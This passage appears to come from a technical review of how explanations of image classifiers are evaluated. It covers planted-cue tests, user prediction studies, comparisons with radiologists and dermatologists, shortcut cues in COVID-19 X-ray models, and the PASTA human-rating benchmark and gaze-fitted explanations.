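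Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute at a time, so they could measure what the classifier had learned. Changing the legs flipped its label in 41.7 percent of pictures, compared with 7.1 percent for colour, 3.9 percent for block shape and 2.6 percent for the background. The last two figures are close, but changing the shape moved the score in a consistent direction, while changing the background moved it at random. The researchers therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant.

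They divided 240 people among three kinds of explanation and kept 192 after removing careless answers:

- The baseline showed 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score, with no further explanation.
- Counterfactuals showed each animal changing gradually from one species to the other. The classifier was an invertible network, which can run backwards from its internal features to a picture, so it produced the changes itself.
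- Concepts showed groups of pictures with highlighted regions that an algorithm had found to activate the network in similar ways.

Participants then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation | Legs | Colour | Shape | Posture | Background | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 70.4 | 95.8 | 80.8 |
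| Counterfactuals | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| Concepts | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

On average, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorting the pictures. They did help people find the colour cue, the kind of false cue that matters most in practice. Many people who missed it had reasoned that colour could not be relevant because both species came in both colours. A counterfactual shows the partial link between colour and species in a single animal.

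Their weakness was that the background also changed very slightly along with the animal. Of the 21 people who noticed this, 12 decided that the background was relevant. The change was real, but the pictures didn't show that it was too small to matter.

People who saw concepts did worse than chance. Colour, shape and legs all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the whole animal could indicate any of them. One participant expected to see only the legs and the end of the spine highlighted if the legs were relevant, but every picture had the whole animal highlighted. Attribution maps also mark regions, so they would probably be ambiguous in the same way, although Sixt and colleagues did not test them.

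### Predicting what the classifier will do

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its labels, including its mistakes. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to test attribution maps on 1,150 people. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, and most groups also saw maps. All participants then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new pictures without maps. One control group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas and were not derived from the classifier.

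Only one of the three tasks had a planted cue. It repeated the wolf-and-husky test, with equal numbers of right and wrong labels so that knowing the animals didn't help. Another task used leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart, and the last used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which an ImageNet classifier had mislabelled. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions.

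| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Input gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

This confirms the original wolf-and-husky result, with a proper comparison group and a test of understanding instead of trust. Grad-CAM raised the share of correct predictions by 21 percentage points. But no map helped significantly with foxes, and Grad-CAM's figure was the lowest.

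Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because maps show only where the evidence is. Knowing the location is enough when one label goes with snow and the other with grass, but not when the map marks the ears of both foxes and the classifier responds to some detail of their shape. They found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two categories looked alike, which supports this explanation. It is plausible, but there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could have produced the same pattern.

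Some of the methods that did best on the deletion test, which measures how faithful a map is to the classifier, were among the least helpful to people working with the wolf and leaf images. A map can accurately reflect the classifier and still be too intricate for anyone to learn from.

The benefit was also small in an earlier study with no planted cue. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers, and half of the participants also saw maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants with maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those without. Both groups did much better on pictures the network got right than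 on those it got wrong, where fewer than half of their predictions were correct.

The maps changed what people thought the network used. When people saw maps, 83.9 percent of the features they named were parts or outlines of the animal, or objects attached to it such as saddles, compared with 54.6 percent without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which maps can't highlight because they have no location. The researchers had not planted a cue, so they could not tell whether the shift towards the animal made people's answers more accurate.

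### Using counterfactuals to remove false cues

Bender and colleagues ask only whether an edited picture still shows what the label requires. An unsuspecting user can answer that more easily than they can say what is wrong with the classifier. In one test, the researchers pasted a copyright tag into portraits and varied its opacity depending on whether the person was smiling. A counterfactual from "smiling" to "not smiling" may then change only the tag. A teacher who sees both pictures can tell that the person is still smiling without suspecting the tag or even noticing it.

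Their procedure, called counterfactual knowledge distillation, repeats four steps:

1. Generate a counterfactual for each picture in the dataset.
2. Ask the teacher whether the feature that defines the label has really changed.
3. If it has, give the edited picture the new label. If it hasn't, keep the old one.
4. Add the edited pictures to the training data and retrain the classifier.

The rejected edits help the classifier most. The original data lacked faces that still smile but have the wrong tag, and adding them trains the classifier to ignore the tag. Because the test pictures usually contain the same false cue, Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by tracking the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher accepts.

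They report that this outperformed other ways of correcting a classifier on five datasets, ranging from grey squares to microscope images of tissue. The teacher can be a person, but judging thousands of pairs takes too long, so for large experiments they propose using a network trained on data without the false cue. Such a network has already learned what the procedure is supposed to teach, and its success doesn't show how well a tired person would do. The procedure also needs a generator that can produce unusual pictures, unlike the one that almost never gave a woman a beard.

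### Why a good map can disagree with people

An explanation that passes a planted-cue test should often score badly against human importance maps. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people asked to mark what identifies the species would mark the bird, but the random labels had made the bird useless to the network. Suppose that the bird fills a fraction $b = 0.20$ of the picture, that a watermark elsewhere fills $a = 0.02$, and that each map is 1 inside its region and 0 outside. Pearson's correlation between the two maps is

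$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{ab}{(1-a)(1-b)}} \approx -0.07$$

The map has an intersection over union of zero and misses in the pointing game. A map that coloured in the bird would get a perfect score on all three measures but would be completely wrong about what the network uses.

The low score is correct because the researchers built the classifier to use something that people do not regard as essential. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that cleaner maps are no reason to prefer SmoothGrad over the plain gradient, since nobody has shown that a faithful map should be smooth. The students who saw snow highlighted behind a husky learned something because they would not have marked the snow themselves.

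Planted cues can help to interpret a low score on an ordinary classifier. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train networks that must use a known cue and check that the explanation method finds it. If a method reliably finds planted ponds and then highlights the pond for an ordinary duck classifier, the mismatch with people is more likely to come from the classifier than from the explanation method. The planted cue has to resemble the suspected one, though, because a method that finds watermarks may miss a blurred background.

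## Comparisons with medical experts

Medical images allow a stricter test of explanations than everyday photographs do, even though ordinary hospital images contain no planted cues. Doctors diagnose from written criteria and can mark the finding, the visible abnormality that supports the diagnosis. For many diseases, a biopsy or laboratory test also shows whether the label is right. If a radiologist would diagnose a collapsed lung from a thin rim of air at its edge, an explanation that only highlights the lungs is not specific enough.

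### Radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. The networks had learned to recognise ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, from labels alone. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the standard. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the standard serves as the noise ceiling.

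Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally did best. In the July 2022 preprint, Grad-CAM's intersection over union with the standard was on average 26.6 percent lower than the second group's, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4 percent lower. Saporta and colleagues counted only X-rays on which the network had detected the finding, so missed diagnoses don't explain the shortfall.

The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2 percent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 65.9 percent lower. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1 percent higher than the radiologists'. Consolidation often has soft edges, so two radiologists may outline it quite differently.

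Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of its poor performance on small findings. For a 320 × 320 pixel image, the last layer of a DenseNet121 has 10 × 10 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. A round lesion 16 pixels across has an area of about 200 pixels, so even if the map marked only the cell containing it, the intersection over union would be about 200/1,024, or 0.20. Saporta and colleagues leave open whether the errors come from the model or the attribution method.

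In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used the same outlines and found a similar gap. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The table gives the percentage of findings for which Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the radiologists' mark.

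| Findings | DenseNet-121 | Transformer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, also marked by a second group (520) | 57.5 | 38.1 | 88.8 |
| Stanford, all (827) | 54.1 | 36.8 | – |
| Training hospital (191) | 48.7 | 18.8 | – |
| Hanoi (1,243) | 32.7 | 22.4 | – |

These figures include findings that the networks missed. When Chapagai and colleagues counted only the Stanford findings that the DenseNet had detected, its hit rate rose to 68.7 percent. The transformer's low figures may be due more to Grad-CAM than to the network, since its Grad-CAM maps agreed poorly with its LIME and Shapley maps, which agreed fairly well with each other.

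Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether a plausible map is a sign that the network is right. A false alarm has no outline to compare with, because there is nothing to mark. They therefore measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the picture that the chest fills}}$$

A map spread evenly over the picture has an $E$ of 1. The DenseNet's median $E$ was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct detections and false alarms. When one correct detection and one false alarm are picked at random, the correct detection had the higher $E$ 48 percent of the time at the training hospital and 62 percent in Hanoi, compared with 50 percent by chance at either site. The network's confidence was a better guide, as it was higher for the correct detection 65 percent of the time at the training hospital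 and 69 percent in Hanoi. Adding $E$ to a warning system based on confidence never helped by more than about one percentage point, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's warnings worse.

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that nobody should be reassured by a heat map that looks right. Their measure supports a narrower claim, because a map that highlights the wrong lung can have the same $E$ as one that highlights the lesion. They did not test whether a radiologist who studied the maps would notice more.

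### Where clinicians look and what they look for

Eye tracking records a radiologist's search as well as its result. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found that Grad-CAM matched gaze on chest X-rays best when the maps for all abnormalities were weighted equally. The paper suggests this is because radiologists have to look for every abnormality, including those that turn out to be absent. A network's maps matched a radiologist's gaze almost as well as other radiologists' gaze did on one correlation measure, but on another type of measure the radiologists agreed with one another much better.

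Radiologists differ in how they search X-rays. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists read the same 41 chest X-rays, and their gaze paths had average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Stefani and colleagues had gaze from only one radiologist, so their X-ray results call for caution. But the five radiologists' gaze did reflect what they were checking for. They examined both lungs for cloudy areas, and concentrated on the top and edges of the lungs for a pneumothorax (escaped air around a collapsed lung).

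Some recent models match expert gaze because they were trained on it. For example, the heat maps in *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) closely follow radiologists' gaze, but this is not evidence that classifiers trained without gaze data use the same regions.

Experts can also read more into a map than it shows. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a classifier correctly recognised Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, from a photograph of a face, and the map highlighted the eyes. A specialist said this helped emphasise their downward slant, a classic sign of the syndrome, but the map marked only the region and the specialist supplied the detail about the slant.

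Surgeons were less satisfied in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, where attribution maps had the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanations tested. One surgeon criticised the map's usefulness rather than its faithfulness, objecting that it focused on the most obvious anatomical boundaries and less on the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

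### Hospital markers and image borders

The best-known medical example of accidental cues comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers trained many classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way. Their positives were 408 X-rays collected largely from scientific publications, and their negatives came from a single American hospital.

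One study computed attribution maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that starts from many real X-rays instead of one blank image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. In one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

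The researchers also trained a pair of generative networks, $G$ to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and $F$ to do the reverse. Converting an X-ray and then converting it back had to roughly restore the original, $F(G(x)) \approx x$, which discourages needless changes. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but the networks also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

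These generators learned from the two collections of X-rays and not from the classifier, so their changes show which cues were available but not which ones the classifier used. The classifiers reliably changed their labels for the generated images, so the changes together were enough to alter the label, but any one of them might have been responsible.

To test the markers separately, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing them by nearly 300. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative X-ray's score more, and none lowered the positive one's more. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray multiplied the odds by about 700.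 Patients were positioned differently in the two collections, and positioning has nothing to do with the disease.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Simpler networks did no better, and the loss remained when only X-rays with visible evidence of COVID-19 counted as positive. Some shortcuts can also work at new hospitals. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam there, and differences in positioning appeared in both pairs of collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee plausibly conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

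Accidental cues can also affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used a separate network to detect each kind of shortcut. It found that sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### What dermatologists saw in altered skin images

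Attribution maps for skin cancer often highlight areas outside the lesion. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps that mostly highlight the background, including one for a melanoma that the network classified correctly. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), the highlighted areas for most types of lesion formed a ring covering the lesion's edge and the nearby skin, whereas dermatologists give most weight to the interior. But an irregular border is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so a ring could mean that the network is using either the lesion's shape or the skin beside it.

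In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to find out what five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, respond to. They tested the classifiers on images of melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, argues in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that attribution maps are unsuited to dermatology because the relevant textures and tones may overlap.

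*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, an earlier version of the paper by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, describes the procedure in detail. For each original image, a generative network made one version that the classifier rated as benign and one that it rated as malignant. Comparing these two with each other, instead of with the original, reduces the risk of mistaking the generator's artifacts for cues. Two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which image was which, said which one in each pair looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The table shows some of the changes they reported over thousands of images.

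| Change | Usual effect on the classifiers | Clinical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | towards melanoma | accepted sign |
| More colours in the lesion | towards melanoma | accepted sign |
| Irregular network of pigment | towards melanoma in three classifiers | accepted sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | differs between classifiers | may reflect age or sun exposure |
| More hair | varies with the type of image | may show where on the body the lesion is |
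| More skin grooves | towards benign in two classifiers | may reflect body site, age or sun exposure |
| Pinker image | differs between classifiers | probably lighting or colour balance |

Darkness of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. Only ModelDerm treated darker lesions as more benign, and it did so in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. It had never trained on such images. A classifier can therefore use an essential cue and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and an attribution map without signs would not show this error.

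In ordinary photographs, darker skin around the lesion pushed all the classifiers towards predicting melanoma. The generated images could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to poor lighting, and either would be a serious fault.

The researchers confirmed the effect of pinkness by shifting the colour of 20,260 real images. One classifier rated pinker images as more benign, and another rated them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. They could not test most of the other changes this way, because no available technique could reliably make a change such as adding a pigment network without altering anything else. The dermatologists' descriptions are also limited, because how often they mentioned a change depended on how easy it was to see as well as on how much the classifier used it, and they could not report patterns they had no words for.

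Scanoma, the app that agreed most closely with dermatologists on which of two images looks more malignant, was not the most accurate classifier. Such agreement is therefore a poor substitute for checking the diagnosis.

### Signs that experts do not know

A cue that experts don't recognise may still be a real sign of disease, because medical criteria include only what doctors have noticed and been able to describe. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* reports that a radiologist had called 38 X-rays from patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 normal, and that a model flagged 17 of them. Most of the radiologists in the study also saw nothing in these X-rays.

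The 17 X-rays alone do not prove that the model detected the disease. If it also flagged 45 percent of X-rays from uninfected patients, 17 out of 38 would be no better than chance. Even a much lower false alarm rate would not show whether the extra information came from the lungs or from the way hospitals X-rayed people they already suspected were infected.

An arithmetic example shows how such a cue can look like a sign. Suppose that each of two hospitals supplies 1,000 X-rays. At hospital A, 900 patients have the disease and every X-ray bears a certain marker, while at hospital B, 100 have it and no X-ray bears the marker. In the combined data, the marker appears on 90 percent of X-rays with the disease and 10 percent of those without, a ratio of 9. Within hospital A it appears on all of them, so the ratio is 1. The useful quantity is

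$$\frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{disease},\, h)}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{no disease},\, h)}$$

where $h$ stands for the hospital, the equipment and everything else about how the image was made. For an accidental cue of this kind, the ratio falls to about 1 once $h$ is fixed. For a real sign, it should stay well away from 1 at hospital after hospital. Good accuracy at a new hospital is weaker evidence, because, as the COVID-19 study found, some shortcuts carry over.

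Following the same patients over time could provide other evidence. If the equipment and positioning stay the same, a real sign of an active disease should usually appear or worsen as the disease does, and fade with recovery. Changing the sign alone should also change the classifier's score more than random changes do. This test shows only that the classifier uses the sign, so it has to be combined with the others. If experts can then learn to see the sign and use it to diagnose new patients correctly, without knowing the test results, there is little reason left to think it is accidental.

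These comparisons require someone to identify the cue first, and attribution maps may not help with that. In *Detection of Myopia from Colour Fundus Photographs Using YOLO-Based Computer-Vision Models*, networks used photographs of the retina to judge whether people were short-sighted. The Grad-CAM maps spread over the back of the eye with no consistent focus, whether the answer was right or wrong. Five ophthalmologists who judged 50 of the photographs agreed only fairly well with one another, so their opinions were not a firm standard either.

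Counterfactual images could give experts something more specific to examine. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, ophthalmologists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones, and the generated ones contained clinically meaningful information. But experts interpret images by comparing them with signs they already know, so they could mistake a new sign for a generator error.

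Some cues reflect a patient's risk of a disease rather than the disease itself. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may indicate long exposure to the sun, which raises the risk of melanoma, and they could remain predictive at every hospital. But they give no more information about whether a lesion is malignant than the patient's history would. If a dermatologist has already accounted for that history, adding the prediction of a classifier that uses these spots would count the same risk twice.

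## Ratings of explanations, and training towards human agreement

Researchers can also show people an explanation and ask whether they agree with it. Ratings are easy to collect and don't require a human importance map. But a rating reflects an overall impression, which can depend on how the explanation looks as well as on which parts of the image it marks.

### What raters preferred

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, introduced PASTA, a collection of 633,000 ratings. It covers 20 explanation methods and 1,000 pictures of indoor scenes, monuments, animals, vehicles and other objects. Fourteen of the methods produce attribution maps, and six produce lists of weighted concepts such as "beak" or "wheel". Many of the methods ran on several networks, which gave 46 combinations. The raters were 24 people aged 19 to 37,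 all based in India, who first received some training. Each explanation received ratings from five of them, on a scale of 1 to 5, for six questions.

The most relevant question was "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?" The other questions were whether the explanation could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, whether people of any background would understand it, and how much it changed when the picture was altered slightly or strongly. The table gives some average scores on the quoted question, from an appendix to the 2024 preprint of *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*.

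| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | – |
| Deep feature factorization | 3.41 | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Score-CAM | 3.32 | 3.19 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| EigenCAM | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| Shapley values | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

FullGrad, which adds up gradients from the pixels and the network's inner layers, scored highest with ResNet-50 but among the lowest with the transformer, so the choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of method.

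Kazmierczak and colleagues report that people tended to prefer attribution maps, especially those from methods like LIME and Shapley values, to concept lists. These two methods did often appear among individual raters' twelve favourites. But on the first question, LIME's average score with ResNet-50 was poor, and maps and concept lists both average about 2.8 if every combination counts equally.

EigenCAM shows the strongest pattern in the responses of the network's last convolutional layer. It does not use the score for any label, so its map would be the same for "cat" as for "dog". With CLIP, people rated it well above Grad-CAM, which does use the label's score. Evidently, a map can look like a good explanation of a label without containing any information about that label.

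The raters also hardly distinguished between an explanation they would have given and one they could trust. For almost every combination, the average scores on these two questions differed by no more than 0.02. Jacovi and Goldberg described this risk. People who trust whatever matches their own reasoning will not notice when the classifier used something else.

### Agreement between raters, and a score that imitates them

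Kazmierczak and colleagues measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}, \qquad A = \sum_{i,j} O_{ij}\Big(1 - \frac{(i-j)^2}{16}\Big)$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of explanations rated $i$ by one source and $j$ by the other, and $A_0$ is the value of $A$ expected by chance. Ratings of 4 and 5 count as 0.94 of a full agreement, and ratings of 1 and 5 count as no agreement.

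A randomly chosen rater matched the most common of the five ratings with probability 0.85 on the first question and 0.73 on ease of understanding. Two raters would agree with each other less often, because each rater's own vote helps determine the most common rating. Even if all five raters gave different ratings, one of them would match the rating chosen to represent the group.

The researchers then trained a program, the PASTA-score, to predict the ratings. An encoder from a vision-language model processes the picture with the heat map laid over it, and a small network converts the result into a rating. The test was hard because both the pictures and the explanation methods were absent from the training data. The best version's agreement with the most common rating was 0.47 on the first question, and no version exceeded 0.24 on the four questions about clarity and stability, so the program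 is a rough substitute for a rater.

The program receives only the label from the classifier, and removing the label barely changed agreement on the first question, which fell from 0.471 to 0.469. The label may be redundant because the encoder can often identify the object without it. But the program may also have learned mainly what kind of heat map people like.

Ratings had almost no relation to faithfulness. The correlation between faithfulness and ratings on the first question was between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how the researchers altered the pixels to test faithfulness. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that ratings and faithfulness measure different things. That is true in principle, but this result is weak evidence for it, because one of their main faithfulness measures hardly distinguished the methods. It averaged between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method with ResNet-50, and about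 0.02 for every method with the transformer and CLIP, so there was little difference between methods for ratings to follow.

### Steering a map towards what people like

Once a program can predict ratings, it can also help to produce explanations. RISE weights each random mask by the classifier's score for what remains visible. Kazmierczak and colleagues replaced this weight with

$$w = \lambda\,S_{\text{people}} + (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{classifier}}$$

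where $S_{\text{people}}$ is the predicted rating and $S_{\text{classifier}}$ is the original weight. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary RISE, and with $\lambda = 1$ only predicted preference counts. The table gives faithfulness followed by the predicted rating for two pictures.

| λ | Room labelled "home or hotel" | Building labelled "Renaissance" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0983 / 4.13 | 0.0692 / 2.82 |
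| 0.7 | 0.0874 / 4.19 | 0.0731 / 2.96 |
| 1 | 0.0326 / 4.32 | 0.0674 / 3.15 |

For the room, faithfulness fell by two thirds while the predicted rating rose by less than 0.2. The map came to mark areas that the original had not, and left out some that it had. For the building, faithfulness hardly changed. Two pictures are too few to show how often either result occurs. The ratings in the table are also the program's predictions, not new human judgements.

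At $\lambda = 1$ the method resembles a program that has learned to outline the duck without using the classifier. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that such explanations may not be useful. The result for the building shows that they can still do about as well as ordinary RISE on a faithfulness test, perhaps because the classifier sometimes uses the parts people like.

A more cautious use of the program is to compute maps with several existing methods and show the one with the highest predicted rating. For ResNet-50, the program selected FullGrad's map for nearly half of the pictures. The selected maps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the methods together. Every map now comes from the classifier, but the selection can still mislead users. If one method marks the pond and another marks the duck, the program will probably choose the map that marks the duck, and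 the user won't see that the methods disagree.

### Ratings and understanding

Kares and colleagues tested whether satisfaction with a map is associated with a better understanding of the classifier. Each of their 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw only one kind of map. For each of 12 ImageNet categories, the participants studied three photographs with maps. They then estimated how often a ResNet-50 labelled that category correctly and predicted which of six other photographs it would label correctly.

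| Map | Satisfaction (1–5) | Error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.98 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.91 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 3.87 | 21.3 points | 40% |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than the other two methods, and to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven automatic measures. Comparing the maps by ratings, task performance and automatic measures therefore led to three different conclusions about which was best.

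The practical differences were small, though. Even with Grad-CAM, people got 37 percent of their predictions wrong, while random guessing would get 50 percent wrong. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped.

The study design may partly explain why satisfaction did not differ, since someone who has seen only LIME maps has nothing to compare them with. The PASTA raters, who saw many kinds of explanation, scored Grad-CAM 0.7 points higher than LIME with the same type of network.

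Kares and colleagues also looked for automatic measures that could replace tests on people. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people's estimates were better when more of the map fell inside the box around the object. A rise of 0.1 in that share went with an error 1.4 to 1.8 points smaller. With other measures, worse scores went with better estimates. For instance, people who saw Grad-CAM or LIME made better estimates when the maps were less stable under small changes to the picture. But these associations each come from only 12 categories, which also differed in how well the network recognised them. Maps that fit the object may be more common in categories whose accuracy is easy to guess.

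### Fitting the explanation to human gaze

If people's gaze shows what they find relevant, researchers can adjust an explanation method until its maps resemble gaze maps. Liu and colleagues did this without changing the network. Their method starts from the same ingredients as Grad-CAM, the responses $A^k$ of a convolutional layer and the slopes of the score with respect to them, and adds eight adjustable numbers. For a single label, the map is

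$$S = G_2 * \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_k \big[G_1 * \varphi_1\big(\tfrac{\partial f}{\partial A^k}\big)\big] \odot \varphi_2(A^k)\Big), \qquad \varphi(t) = \alpha^{+}\max(t,0) + \alpha^{-}\min(t,0)$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ blur what follows them, each with an adjustable width and strength. The functions $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ each use two numbers to rescale positive and negative values separately. Liu and colleagues chose all eight numbers to make the maps as similar as possible to human gaze, then tested these settings on other pictures.

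The image classification experiments used gaze from the naming and explaining tasks of Qi and colleagues, and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Xception. The fitted maps matched gaze better than Grad-CAM did, with a Pearson correlation above 0.7 for gaze from the explaining task, but they were slightly less faithful on most deletion and insertion tests. The gaze maps had been less faithful than Grad-CAM, so fitting the explanations to gaze moved them away from what the classifiers used.

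The result was different for object detectors, which find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. Liu and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched street scenes for vehicles, and compared their gaze with explanation maps for two detectors. On most tests, the human gaze maps were more faithful to the detectors than the existing explanations were, although the people knew nothing about the detectors. Fitting the explanation maps to human gaze improved their plausibility and, on most tests, their faithfulness. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detectors use similar features, which existing methods had failed to show. This is plausible, because a detector is penalised in training for putting the box in the wrong place, whereas a classifier can get the right label from the background.

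However, most of the improvement came from blurring. The table gives the Pearson correlation with gaze, then the insertion score, where a higher score means a more faithful explanation.

| Adjustments | YOLO-v5s | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 / 0.010 | 0.54 / 0.056 |
| Blurring only | 0.67 / 0.081 | 0.64 / 0.132 |
| All | 0.69 / 0.084 | 0.72 / 0.129 |

The original maps for YOLO-v5s marked very small areas, and those for Faster R-CNN had a grid pattern. Blurring repairs both faults, so an ordinary blur chosen without any gaze data might have done nearly as well. However, the fitted numbers still gave more faithful maps than the other methods on a different collection of pictures with 80 kinds of object.

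One of the fitted adjustments makes the maps harder to interpret. For both detectors, the method learned to turn negative slopes into positive contributions, so a map can highlight a region that lowers the score for "car" in the same way as one that raises it.

### Training the network towards human maps

Adjusting an explanation can't change which cues the classifier uses; researchers have to change the network to do that. When only the explanation is adjusted, the network still computes the same score for every picture, including pictures with parts covered or replaced, so the same sets of regions remain sufficient and necessary.

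Fel and colleagues, whose survey of 84 networks found weak agreement with ClickMe maps, tried to raise that agreement with a training procedure they call the neural harmonizer. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce its labelling error. The harmonizer adds a penalty for differences between the network's attribution map $g(x)$ and the human importance map $H$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\lVert z(P_i\,g(x))^{+} - z(P_i\,H)^{+} \big\rVert_2 \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

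The map $g(x)$ is the input gradient. $P_i$ shrinks both maps to a coarser scale $i$, so that they must agree in broad outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ shifts and rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which stops the network from reducing the penalty just by making all its gradients larger or smaller. The plus sign keeps only above-average values, so the network doesn't have to match the order of unimportant background pixels. The last term discourages large weights. For photographs without a ClickMe map, the training used only the labelling error.

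The vision transformer improved most. Its agreement with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent of the noise ceiling, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4 percent. A VGG16 and a ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while a fourth network agreed more with people but changed little in accuracy. The human maps may not explain all of the gain in accuracy, because the networks were also trained with other techniques. Fel and colleagues checked that a ResNet-50 and a VGG16 trained the same way without the human maps only matched their published accuracy, but they mention no such check for the transformer.

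A score of 72.6 percent means less for a network that learned from ClickMe maps than for one that never used them. However, harmonised networks also agreed better with the Clicktionary maps, which cover different photographs. In the test with partly hidden animals and vehicles, the way the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose with the visible area was also much closer to the pattern in people, although nothing in its training rewarded this. The second result is more important because the test compares labels instead of maps.

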